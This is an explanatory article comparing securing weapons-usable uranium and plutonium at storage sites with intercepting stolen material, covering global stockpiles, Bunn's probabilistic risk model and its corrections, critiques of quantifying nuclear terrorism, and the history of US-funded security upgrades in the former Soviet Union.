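# Securing nuclear material at its source versus intercepting it in transit

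## The materials, the route to a bomb, and the two places to stop it

Nuclear security is the effort to keep nuclear weapons, and the materials needed to make them, out of the hands of thieves and terrorists. The gravest case is a terrorist group exploding a nuclear bomb in a city. Such a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments control nearly all of both. They can guard, count and remove the material where they store it, or try to intercept it after a theft. Many specialists argue that securing it at the source works better. Some people now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, that restricting access to a dangerous AI model does more good than defending against its misuse.

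### The two materials

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, an isotope (a variety of the atom) that cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment plants raise that share, now mostly with gas centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium with up to 5% uranium-235. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90%.

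The 20% line is a convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has long treated uranium above it as directly usable in weapons, and most national security rules do the same. The fissile materials appendix in Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites studies that support a lower line. Officials use the line to decide which buildings get serious guards. Some American-funded upgrades once covered only sites whose HEU was at least 80% uranium-235. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, wanted that policy changed because less enriched material is dangerous too.

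Plutonium comes from reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It leaves the reactor inside spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste that makes the fuel very hard to steal. A reprocessing plant extracts it chemically, and the separated plutonium no longer has that protection. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90% plutonium-239, but the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel, which contains 50–60%, is still usable in a weapon. A count of what terrorists might steal therefore has to include civilian plutonium. Specialists refer to HEU and separated plutonium together as weapons-usable material.

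### Why a group would have to steal or buy it

Making HEU or plutonium requires industrial plants. HEU requires an enrichment plant, and fourteen countries operate them, according to *Fissile material stocks*, an inventory by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Plutonium requires a reactor and then a reprocessing plant. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, judged that producing either material was beyond the plausible reach of any terrorist group. More than 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the 1940s, went into producing the material.

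Bunn also pointed out that if the material was nine tenths of the work, a group that already had it would face a much smaller task than the Manhattan Project did. Repeated government studies, in the United States and elsewhere, concluded that a technically sophisticated group might be able to make a crude bomb once it had the material, which is the main obstacle.

A group without its own supply could steal the material, buy it from a thief, or receive it from a government. Bunn thought a government transfer highly unlikely, because investigators might trace the material back and retaliation would destroy the regime. Two years earlier, in *Securing Nuclear Stockpiles Worldwide*, Bunn had written that a government might still do it if it were desperate for money, or about to fall and bent on revenge. Some cases could also fall between theft and government transfer. Bunn imagined a North Korean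 general selling a bomb's worth of plutonium without the rest of the government knowing.

The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which the US Congress ordered, reached much the same conclusion, that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state were complicit, lost control of its stocks, or collapsed. Better locks and book-keeping mainly help prevent loss of control. They help somewhat if a state is collapsing, and hardly at all if a government has decided to hand material over.

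### From storage to attack

To set off a nuclear bomb, plotters must acquire the material, transport it, make a device, and deliver it. The plot has to succeed at every step, so governments have several chances to stop it. They know in advance where acquisition must take place, because they know (or ought to know) where the material is, but they do not know where the later steps would happen.

Source security works on the first step by guarding, counting, consolidating or removing weapons-usable material where a state or company holds it. Counting matters as much as fences and armed guards, because staff who do not know exactly what a site holds cannot tell that something is gone. Bunn reported that in virtually all the thefts known by 2009, nobody had noticed the loss until the authorities seized the material. Guards must also watch their own colleagues. According to an October 2026 article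 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that grades countries on nuclear security, insiders (people with authorised access who steal or help others to steal) have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage.

Interdiction means finding and stopping stolen material between its theft and its use. A good deal of the money has gone to radiation detectors at border crossings, and police and intelligence officers do the rest of the work. In 2007, Bunn recommended closer cooperation between countries' police and intelligence services, and stings in which officers pose as buyers to draw out sellers, or the reverse. He also suggested persuading the local chieftains who control some of the most dangerous borders to report nuclear shipments. These methods don't depend on detecting radiation, so they avoid the problem that HEU gives off too little for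 detectors to find it easily.

Source security covers nuclear material until it leaves authorised hands. It therefore includes a guarded convoy taking plutonium from one authorised site to another. Bunn called such shipments the stage at which material is most vulnerable to open, violent theft. Source security also includes a detector at a plant's exit, which can catch a thief before the material gets away. Police work against a group that has not yet obtained any material fits neither source security nor interception well, and Bunn listed it separately.

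American officials often call everything done after a theft the "second line of defence". The National Academies use the phrase for detecting and recapturing weapons or material, and put denying access ahead of it. Second Line of Defense was also the name of a US programme that installed detectors at foreign borders.

### How much there is, and who holds it

At the beginning of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, or about 1,810 tonnes of weapons-usable material in total, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). These figures exclude material still in spent fuel. IPFM also supplied the country estimates in Kristensen and Korda, which total 5 tonnes less because the two publications treat some civilian plutonium differently. The table below uses the Kristensen and Korda estimates, in tonnes, and adds HEU and plutonium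 together.

| Owner | HEU | Separated plutonium | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 193 | 873 |
| United States | 476 | 88 | 564 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 120 | 143 |
| France | 29 | 105 | 134 |
| Japan | under "other states" | 44 | 44 |
| India | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| China | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Iran | 0.3 | none listed | 0.3 |
| North Korea | uncertain | 0.04 | uncertain |
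| Other states | more than 4 | none listed | more than 4 |
| World | 1,240 | 565 | 1,805 |

Russia and the United States hold 79% of the total material, according to the 2026 edition of the Nuclear Security Index (NTI, 2026), and the table shows nearly the same share. Many of these figures are estimates, though. The figure for Russia's military HEU could be wrong by 120 tonnes in either direction, which is more than all the HEU outside Russia and the United States (about 84 tonnes).

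A country's plutonium can also be stored abroad. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes but keeps only 8.6 tonnes at home. The rest is in France and the United Kingdom, which have to guard it along with their own plutonium.

Shortly before the 2026 index appeared, NTI put the number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material at 22. NTI also uses a figure of 50 countries and areas, which includes places that have nuclear facilities but no weapons-usable material. Older writing gives much higher numbers, such as Bunn's 2007 figures of 2,300 tons in more than 40 countries, which still circulate. Stocks and the number of countries holding them have both fallen since, although Bunn's country count and NTI's count of 22 may not use the same threshold for how much material qualifies.

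About 1,240 tonnes of today's total, most of it HEU, is in weapons or available to weapons programmes. The remaining 570 tonnes or so is mostly plutonium. It comes from civilian industry, or from weapons programmes whose governments have promised not to use it for weapons again. These statistics class it as "not available for weapons" because of its purpose or a government's promise, but it would be just as useful to a thief.

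International inspectors or foreign monitors cover only about a tenth of the world total, and nearly all of what they cover is plutonium. That tenth includes 15 tonnes in Russia that American inspectors have a right to monitor but, IPFM suspects, no longer visit. For the other nine tenths, outsiders largely have to take the holder's word that nothing is missing. The IAEA reported 274.8 kilograms of HEU in Iran in February 2025 and 408.6 kilograms that May. Israel and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026, and by March 2026 Kristensen and Korda's yearbook chapter listed the material as outside safeguards.

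The size of a stockpile is a poor guide to where theft is most likely. Pakistan owns less than half of one percent of the world's stock, yet Bunn put it among the three greatest risks in 2009 because the armed groups around its sites were strong and people working inside the sites might sympathize with them. The others were Russia, which had an enormous number of buildings to protect, and the roughly 130 research reactors that then ran on HEU, many of them with minimal security. Small holdings can also matter. States without nuclear weapons have only about 4 tonnes of HEU between them, but that is 158 "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for an amount large enough to raise concern about a weapon.

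NTI found that the amount of HEU worldwide is falling slowly, even though several countries are adding to their stocks, and that countries that reprocess spent fuel are accumulating plutonium quickly. India and Pakistan still produce material for military use, and experts believe that Israel does too.

### How the choice became a policy question

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material largely by controlling people, with closed cities, closed borders and a feared security service. Much of that protection disappeared when the state collapsed in 1991. Bunn recalled that Russian sites in the 1990s had gaping holes in their fences and no detectors to raise an alarm if someone walked out with plutonium in a briefcase. In several cases, one person with no particular plan stole HEU or plutonium. The United States first tried to prevent theft at the source. Cooperative Threat Reduction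 (CTR), the programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored in 1991, paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states, and related programmes improved the guarding and counting of material.

The attacks of September 2001 made nuclear terrorism a much more urgent concern in Washington. Al-Qaeda had tried repeatedly to buy stolen nuclear material, and two Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden shortly before the attacks. Work to secure material at its source continued, but the United States now also spent large sums on radiation detectors at borders and ports, both at home and abroad. It had to decide how much to spend on each approach.

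Bunn argued in 2007 that securing stockpiles was the most effective single step, and that everything after a theft amounted to "looking for needles in haystacks". He still thought better border detection was worth paying for, since it would make a smuggler's work harder and less certain, but he objected to relying on it. The dispute has mostly been about how to balance the two approaches and where the next dollar does the most good, and few people have proposed giving up either.

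In April 2009 President Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years, and a series of international summits kept leaders' attention on the problem until 2016. Cooperation has since declined, especially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In its 2026 index, NTI found that nuclear security conditions had deteriorated dramatically in both Russia and the United States. The US score fell further than any country's had between two editions, mainly because the national nuclear regulator had lost some of its independence.

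## The argument for stopping theft at the source

The case for securing nuclear material at its source took its present form in the 1990s, when badly guarded material in the former Soviet Union was the pressing worry. In *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium in the United States and the Former Soviet Union*, Bunn and Holdren (1997) argued that preventing a theft is far easier than finding and recovering stolen material, so the most efficient policy is to control the material where it is. They ranked programmes against smuggling second. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, brought the argument to a wider public in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, and Bunn developed it over the following years. It later became close to official doctrine in Washington. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the Biden administration's strategy described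 reducing, eliminating and securing nuclear and radioactive material as the most effective way to prevent its acquisition and use.

The claim compares two policies, which makes it harder to establish than it looks. It draws on five premises:

1. Terrorists cannot make HEU or plutonium.
2. The holders of the material know where it is.
3. After a theft it could be anywhere.
4. Its radiation is weak.
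5. Smugglers can avoid the crossings that have detectors.

### Which premises are facts

A nuclear bomb requires HEU or plutonium, which Allison called "a fact of physics" in *ban their bomb*, an article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center. Terrorists almost certainly cannot make either material, but this is a judgement about money, time and skill. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Allison (2004) said that production takes a multibillion-dollar investment and a large plant that needs about a decade of work. Iran had by then been trying for some eighteen years.

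Allison argued that nuclear material is a chokepoint, and that if governments guarded all of it as well as the United States guards the gold in Fort Knox, the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack would fall to nearly zero. This follows if the guarding is perfect. But an attack needs both material and delivery, so a perfect border would protect a country just as completely from a bomb coming from abroad. In practice, guards and borders both fail sometimes. To show that money does more good at the source, Allison and Bunn therefore need the other four premises, about how much each kind of defence can achieve.

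According to Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, the great advantage of working at the source is knowing where the material is. That knowledge depends on records, and it is incomplete. Holders know which buildings contain the material, but they are less sure how much is there. Bunn explained in *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* that Soviet accountants tracked nuclear material to monitor production, not to detect theft, so nobody will ever know how much is missing. Even the United States had about two tons of plutonium officially unaccounted for. Bunn thought it unlikely that anyone had stolen it, but no one could rule it out.

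A government that knows where all its sites are may still not know which to fix first. In 2007 Bunn complained that neither the US government nor the IAEA appeared to have a ranked list of the world's riskiest facilities. His doctoral thesis, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (Bunn, 2007), proposed a method for drawing one up that combined each site's security, the threats around it, and the quantity and quality of its material.

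Stolen material could be anywhere, partly because enough for a bomb fits in a suitcase. Bunn wrote that the problems of finding it "multiply a thousandfold" once it is out of the door. The number is a figure of speech, but an episode from October 2001 gives some idea of the difficulty. Allison recounted how a CIA agent with the code name Dragon Fire reported that al-Qaeda had a small nuclear bomb in New York. Officials had no grounds for dismissing the report. Vice President Cheney and several hundred other people left Washington so that a government would survive if the bomb was there instead, and nuclear specialists went to New York to look for radiation. They eventually concluded that the report was probably wrong. Bunn saw little chance of finding a real bomb within 48 hours, even if a warning named the city.

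Plutonium emits weak radiation and highly enriched uranium (HEU) emits even less, so detectors can miss both. How often this happens depends on the equipment and the conditions. The argument also depends on smugglers being able to avoid monitored crossings. Long stretches of many borders have no inspectors, but specialists dispute whether a nuclear smuggler would know where to go and could go there freely.

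### Goal lines and haystacks

In both 2006 and 2007, Bunn compared protecting the United States by catching nuclear material at its border to a football team defending at its own goal line. He noted that the border runs for thousands of kilometres, much of it through unguarded wilderness, and that millions of people and vehicles cross it legitimately every year. Thousands of tons of illegal drugs and hundreds of thousands of migrants also get across, he added, despite massive efforts to stop them. He also compared the task to finding a needle in a haystack.

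The goal line comparison fits a country's own border, where a miss leaves very little time to do anything else. It fits a detector near the scene of a theft less well, because police further along the route would still have a chance. The haystack comparison applies to people searching for radiation with no idea where to look. Police often do have an idea, because a thief who wants money has to find a buyer. Bunn himself regarded the difficulty of bringing buyer and seller together as a major barrier for terrorists. Each side has to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent, and none of the known cases of stolen HEU or plutonium seemed to have involved a real buyer or come close to a sale.

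Known cases of nuclear theft support only limited conclusions, because in most of them the authorities seized the material. Competent thieves with good connections may therefore be missing from the record, and it is impossible to say what fraction of thefts interdiction has caught. Police sometimes recover stolen material, but only after guards have failed to prevent the theft.

### Bunn's model

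Bunn tried to quantify the problem in a 2006 article. Some earlier modellers had given every facility a fixed chance of theft, so risk rose in proportion to the number of facilities. Others had made risk proportional to the quantity of material. Bunn instead assumed that a few groups make a few attempts, and asked how likely each attempt is to end in an explosion. In his model, a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, because either has as much as a thief needs.

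Bunn supposed that two groups in the world were interested in nuclear weapons and capable enough to have some chance of success. Each had a 0.3 probability of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or material in any year, which gives an expected 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. A group could try one of four routes. Each route's contribution is the chance that a group picks it multiplied by the chance that it works. The last column shows the contributions after a set of security upgrades that Bunn imagined.

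| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance it works | Contribution | After upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Theft by or with insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Black-market purchase | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| Transfer from a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 | 0.111 |

An attempt to acquire material therefore succeeds one time in five. Bunn estimated that a group with the material has a 0.4 chance of producing a working device, and that a group with a device has a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The probability that an attempt leads to an attack is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

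Each attempt fails with probability 0.944, so the chance that all six attempts in a decade fail is 0.944⁶, or about 0.71. That leaves a 29% chance of at least one nuclear attack in ten years. By coincidence, the security experts Senator Lugar polled in 2005 also gave an average answer of 29%.

Bunn estimated the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss was $1.17 trillion a decade. If the ten-year risk were only 1%, the expected loss would still be $40 billion.

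Bunn supposed that security upgrades would halve the success rate of both kinds of theft. They would cut the success rate of black-market attempts by only 40%, because they don't affect material that thieves already have. He also supposed that groups would notice their worse prospects and make 20% fewer attempts. Together, these changes would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%.

### How much interdiction would match it?

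Comparing the 14% with border detection is unfair, because part of the improvement comes from discouraging attempts, and good detectors might discourage some too. If the number of attempts stays at six a decade, the upgrades alone reduce the risk to about 17%.

Interdiction could get the same result by stopping about 45% of the deliveries that would otherwise succeed. Bunn's formula has no separate term for interdiction. He counted moving the material to a workshop as part of making a device, and moving the bomb to its target as part of delivery, but cutting either factor by a given percentage has the same effect. The next table compares several cases, all calculated from his starting values.

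| Case | Success per attempt | Attempts in ten years | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.6% | 6 | 29% |
| Bunn's upgrades, with fewer attempts | 3.1% | 4.8 | 14% |
| The same upgrades, attempts unchanged | 3.1% | 6 | 17% |
| Interdiction stops 45% of deliveries | 3.1% | 6 | 17% |
| Interdiction stops 15% of deliveries | 4.8% | 6 | 25% |
| Upgrades, then interdiction stops 15% | 2.6% | 6 | 15% |

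Stopping 45% is a demanding target. If detectors catch nine out of ten of the bombs or loads that pass through them, half of all smugglers would have to use a monitored crossing for the total to reach 45%. If only one in six did, detectors would stop 15% and the ten-year risk would still be about 25%. In 2007, when detectors were being installed at crossings from North Korea into China, Bunn advised against relying on such measures to cut the risk of a state transfer by more than a few per cent. If interdiction stopped 5% of all deliveries, the ten-year risk would be 28%.

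However, nothing in the formula favours stopping theft at the source. As Bunn pointed out in a note, the result is linear in each of the main probabilities, so halving the chance of acquisition, of making a device or of delivery lowers the ten-year risk to the same 16%. Halving the number of attempts has almost exactly the same effect. *Securing the Bomb 2010* calls nuclear security the point on the terrorists' path where governments can do most (Bunn 2010). That claim depends on a belief from outside the model about which probability governments can halve, at what cost and how reliably.

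Bunn believed this because sites tend to have about as much security as their country's rules require, and with no binding global standard, those rules differ widely. Some research reactors with HEU had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Thieves are more likely to choose the weakest sites and to succeed there, so those sites account for most of the danger. Upgrading or emptying a small number of them might therefore remove a large part of the risk for a modest sum. Bunn thought the actual reduction in theft might well exceed the halving in his example. Having fewer sites also helps, because a government can guard each one better for less money and fewer employees have the access a thief needs.

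In 1997 Bunn and Holdren put the remaining American cost of upgrading the former Soviet sites at somewhat more than half a billion dollars. On the 2006 figures, a successful theft leads to a $4 trillion attack 28% of the time, which makes the expected loss $1.12 trillion per theft. The programme would therefore pay for itself if it had about one chance in two thousand of preventing a single theft. This is a strong argument for securing the sites, but it does little to show that doing so is better than interception, since losses on that scale would also justify a great deal of spending on borders.

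There are also limits to how cheap source security can be. Bunn expected that sites in Pakistan would need much heavier protection than comparable sites in Canada, because the groups operating in Pakistan are more capable. He also warned that an adversary who studies the defences for their weakest point might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons. Simple measures can stop a handful of lightly armed outsiders or one dishonest employee, but stopping large trained teams or a big conspiracy of insiders is complex and expensive. Nobody knows how far a terrorist group could increase its strength.

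### Errors and assumptions in the numbers

The printed article has a misprint in the line that adds up the four routes. The last term appears as 0.2 × 0.5, but it should be 0.2 × 0.05 according to Bunn's list of inputs, and his answer of 0.056 is correct for 0.05.

Another error changes one of Bunn's results. He reported that a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates 20% of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed would cut the ten-year risk to 9.4%. He appears to have started from 0.034, the probability of an attack in a year, instead of 0.056, the probability that an attempt succeeds. With the correct number, the risk falls to about 15%.

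In the published figures, a "modestly successful" counterterrorism campaign leaves a much lower risk than the source upgrades do, 9.4% compared with 14%. After the correction, the two are about equal. Neither result is evidence about real policies, because Bunn chose the size of both effects for illustration. But counterterrorism is a serious competitor for the same money, and it need not involve guarding a site or catching a smuggler. In *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, Allison (2018) wrote that the main reason al-Qaeda had not gone further was the campaign that killed or captured most of the group's leaders.

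Bunn presented the inputs as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. The evidence behind them is thin. He knew of three to six attempts at acquisition in the previous fifteen years, which would put each group's yearly probability of an attempt at 0.1 to 0.2. He used 0.3 to allow for undetected attempts. With the known attempts alone, the ten-year risk would be between 11% and 21%.

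Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or shipment with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material, and none of the confirmed insider thefts appeared to be the work of terrorists. The closest case involved a Russian businessman who offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client, according to evidence at a 2003 trial. Bunn conceded that his estimate of a 20% chance of success on the black market might be too high, given how many sellers had offered worthless material. The estimate of a 20% chance that a group would approach a state might also be too high, since there was no historical evidence of such an attempt.

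The comparison with interdiction is more reliable than the forecast, because the 45% is just the proportional fall in the chance of acquisition, from 0.20 to 0.111, and doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the chances of making and delivering a device. It does depend on the assumed effect of the upgrades and the mix of routes, above all the small share that Bunn gave to states. If the misprint were correct and states agreed to half of all requests, they would supply about a third of successful acquisitions. The same upgrades would then reduce acquisition by only 31%, and interdiction would have to stop only 31% of deliveries to match them. Someone who thinks a government might well hand over a bomb therefore has good reason to value interdiction more than Bunn did.

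The steps are also not independent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how analysts can capture dependencies among events by calculating a scenario's probability as a series of conditional probabilities. Bunn's general formula allows for this by letting each probability vary by group and by attempt, but in his example every group is alike. A group able to rob a well-guarded site would probably also be better than most at building and delivering a bomb. Upgrades that stop only the weaker groups would then reduce risk by less than the percentages imply, since many of those groups would have failed later anyway. The same applies to border detectors that catch only clumsy smugglers.

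### Can anyone put a number on it?

Robert Downes and Christopher Hobbs, of King's College London, argued in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (2017) that there is too little relevant experience for anyone, however expert, to attach a meaningful probability to nuclear terrorism. An insurer can estimate the risk posed by young drivers from thousands of accidents, but Bunn's estimate for black-market purchases rested on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which had succeeded. In Downes and Hobbs's view, numbers based on so little evidence show only how strongly an analyst believes something.

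They offered the spread of published estimates as evidence. Allison had called an attack more likely than not, while the sceptic John Mueller put the chance at about one in three billion a year, a gap of nine orders of magnitude. But Allison was talking about a decade, and they treated his figure as annual. A 51% chance over ten years is about 7% a year, which is still roughly 200 million times Mueller's estimate, so the correction doesn't undermine their argument.

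Events since then have not settled how large the risk is. Allison had bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before the end of 2014. He lost, but defended the estimate by comparing it to a slightly weighted coin, since one toss gives very little evidence of the weighting. He then forecast a chance of 51% or more for the period up to the end of 2024, and again no attack came. If both forecasts had been right, two decades without an attack would still have happened about one time in four. Bunn's model fits the record better, since a risk of 29% a decade gives about an even chance of twenty years without an attack. The quiet years count somewhat against the higher estimates, but they can't show whether the risk was always small or whether better security and counterterrorism reduced it.

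Downes and Hobbs also criticised the form of Bunn's model. It is an event tree, a method engineers use for systems such as nuclear reactors, and it treats an attack as a chain of steps, each with a fixed probability. Fixed probabilities suit parts such as valves, but terrorists adapt to the defences they face. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed a similar number of people. An event tree also requires the analyst to state in advance how likely terrorists are to choose each route, although a useful model ought to predict those choices. The US National Research Council had made the same complaint in 2008 about official estimates of bioterrorism risk.

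Bunn had anticipated part of this. His article described terrorists as playing a continuing strategic game with governments, and he included the 20% fall in attempts to account for it. But he chose that figure himself, and the formula has no term for thieves responding to an upgrade by moving to another site or becoming stronger.

In *Nuclear terrorism: There is no spoon*, a shorter essay from the same year, Downes and Hobbs advised decision-makers to leave numerical likelihoods out of their deliberations altogether, but they wanted to keep the models. They thought Bunn's had been valuable because it divided one intractable question into smaller ones and tied each to a policy, so that people who disagree can find out where they differ. They recommended that groups of experts work through such models together, and that modellers include the adversary's responses.

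Adversaries can weaken both kinds of defence by adapting, though probably not equally. A smuggler who learns of a new detector can try another way across the border, and a thief who finds one site well guarded can look for one with weaker security. Governments can list the sites, and can shorten the list by removing the material from some of them, but they have no such list of the ways across a border. This part of Bunn's argument does not depend on the model's numbers.

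## Guarding and counting material: the upgrades in the former Soviet Union

Bunn's case for stopping theft at the source depends on governments being able to make sites much harder to rob at a price they are willing to pay. The largest attempt to do this was in the former Soviet Union, where the United States and Russia worked together from 1993 to 2014 and greatly improved security at dozens of sites. It is harder to say how many thefts this work prevented, because known thefts had become rare before the upgrades reached most of the material.

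### How the Soviet system failed

Soviet security relied on watching people. A worker in a closed city had almost no chance of meeting a foreign buyer, so weak fences and loose inventories mattered less. After 1991 that isolation ended, but the fences and inventories stayed as they were. Many nuclear workers also had a new motive to steal, since inflation had reduced the value of their pay, which often came late.

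In 1992 an employee of Luch, a research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, a little at a time over several months. Nobody there noticed because the institute's accounts allowed for some loss in processing. The police caught him only by chance, while pursuing other thieves. The next year, thieves twice took uranium fuel from Russian naval facilities, and a prosecutor who investigated those thefts said potatoes were guarded better.

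In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn counted these three thefts among roughly 20 well-documented cases of theft and smuggling, although none of the three is in the IAEA's database of government-confirmed incidents. He noted that the known thefts were all of material, never a finished weapon, and happened in ordinary times rather than during coups or unrest. He considered complacency the main cause of weak security.

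He drew much of his evidence for this from the United States. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, set no security rules for private companies that held weapons-usable material, because it assumed they would look after anything so valuable. One government report includes a photograph of 48 kilograms of HEU unguarded at an airport. Stricter rules tended to follow a shock, such as the attack on the Munich Olympics in 1972, and the companies resisted them each time. When the commission first required a couple of armed guards on some shipments, the industry complained that this was unnecessary and probably wouldn't work.

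### How protection, control and accounting work

American specialists brought to Russia an approach called material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), which they had developed for their own sites, mostly from the 1970s onwards. Protection deals mainly with intruders, control limits what people with authorised access can do, and accounting is supposed to reveal a loss.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2001 report by the audit office of the US Congress, the new systems in Russia were meant to detect, delay and respond to attempts at theft. These functions depend on one another, because barriers are of little use if nobody knows that someone is trying to get through them. Suppose that guards need six minutes to reach a vault in force. If a sensor at the outer fence raises the alarm when intruders still have ten minutes of barriers ahead of them, the guards arrive with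 four minutes to spare. If that sensor is broken and the first alarm comes when the intruders have only three minutes of barriers left, the guards arrive three minutes late.

Barriers do little to stop an insider, who has permission to pass them. Many sites therefore require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the material. If one worker in a hundred would steal given the chance, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be willing to steal only one time in ten thousand. The actual risk is higher because conspirators seek each other out. The rule also fails if the second person gets bored and stops watching.

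Accounting compares what a site should have with what it does have. For a plant that processes material, staff calculate the following figure for each period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

With perfect measurements, the balance would be zero unless something had gone missing, but measurements are never perfect. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The error in the annual balance is then about 10 kilograms, so a thief could take 10 kilograms, more than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, and leave a gap no bigger than measurement error might produce.

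If the plant investigated every gap, it would be investigating constantly. If the standard deviation of the error is 10 kilograms and managers want no more than one false alarm in twenty years, they have to ignore any gap below about 16 kilograms. A theft of 10 kilograms would then set off the alarm only about one time in four. A thief would have to take about 33 kilograms for managers to have a 95% chance of noticing.

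Measuring more often helps detect a quick theft. The plant handles about 83 kilograms a month, with an error of about 0.8 kilograms, so a sudden loss of 10 kilograms would be obvious. But if the thief spreads the theft over a year, each month's loss is about the same size as that month's error. Adding up the monthly gaps would still expose the theft if the errors were random. Random errors partly cancel, so the yearly total would be off by only about 3 kilograms. But if an instrument is wrong by the same 1% every month, the errors don't cancel and add up to the full 10 kilograms over the year.

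These difficulties arise when a plant handles material in bulk, as a powder or liquid. Finished items are much easier to account for, because staff can count them and fit each container with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Bunn and Holdren expected upgrades at warhead stores to cost less than those at material sites, partly for this reason.

The American accounts illustrate the scale of the problem. In 1996 the Energy Department reported that it could not account for 2.8 tons of plutonium. By 2012 the figure had fallen to 2.4 tons, because some of the plutonium had turned up in buildings the department was closing. A similar report on HEU listed 3.2 tons as unaccounted for. Bunn attributed the gaps to waste and to overestimates of past production. Because accounts can be this inaccurate, sites also need two-person rules, seals and detectors at the exits.

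### From no access to 210 buildings

The Defense Department's Nunn-Lugar programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), provided the first money for the upgrades. Work on material sites and warhead stores began in 1993, and the Energy Department set up its own MPC&A programme in 1995, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

In early 1994 Russia still barred Americans from all facilities that stored separated plutonium or HEU, even civilian ones, and the United States had spent less than $3 million on MPC&A there. According to Bunn and Holdren, this changed quickly once the first projects succeeded and the two sides began to trust each other. By 1997 work was under way at 44 of the more than 50 locations in the former Soviet Union that held the material in kilogram quantities, and the annual budget had reached $113 million. The people running the programme thought that money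 was no longer the main constraint. Each site had only a few people who could design and install a new system, and American nonproliferation export controls delayed the security equipment.

The Energy Department worked in two stages. Rapid upgrades closed the most obvious gaps, for instance by bricking up windows and putting radiation detectors at doors. Comprehensive upgrades took longer and added improvements such as modern fences, alarms, access systems and computerised accounts. In 1998 the department issued criteria for what a site needed. GAO found that the resulting systems were less stringent than American ones and were meant to stop a single employee or a small group of criminals.

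In January 2001 a task force under Howard Baker, a former Republican leader of the Senate, and Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel, reviewed the Energy Department's programmes in Russia. It called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material the most urgent unmet threat to American national security, and recommended spending up to $30 billion over eight to ten years. Actual spending stayed well below the $3 billion or more a year that this implied. A few years later, Bunn put all American programmes to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction abroad, including chemical and biological ones, at roughly $1 billion a year, less than a quarter of one per cent of the defence budget. By comparison, the Energy Department was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security at its own sites by 2012.

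The attacks of September 2001 led the department to bring forward its deadline for completing comprehensive upgrades to the end of 2008. According to the NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that ran the programme, Presidents Bush and Putin promised in 2005 to continue the work beyond that date and to pay more attention to the training and discipline of the staff who looked after the material. The table shows how far the upgrades had got at various points. American fiscal years end on 30 September.

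| Date | Progress in the former Soviet Union | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1994 | Russia allows no access to its storage sites | Bunn and Holdren |
| 1997 | Work under way at 44 of more than 50 locations | Bunn and Holdren |
| February 2000 | New systems in 113 of 332 buildings | GAO |
| End of fiscal 2004 | At least rapid upgrades for 46% of about 600 tons of material; comprehensive upgrades for 26% | Bunn |
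| End of fiscal 2008 | Comprehensive upgrades in about 75% of buildings | Bunn |
| End of fiscal 2009 | Upgrades finished in 210 of 229 planned buildings | Bunn |

The rows count different things, and the choice of unit greatly affects how complete the work appears. At the end of fiscal 2004, comprehensive upgrades were complete at about 70% of the sites but covered only 26% of the material, or roughly 156 tons. Thirteen years after the Soviet collapse, more than 300 tons still lacked even rapid upgrades. The programme had started with the smaller and less secret sites. Most of the 113 buildings in the count for 2000 held small amounts of material.

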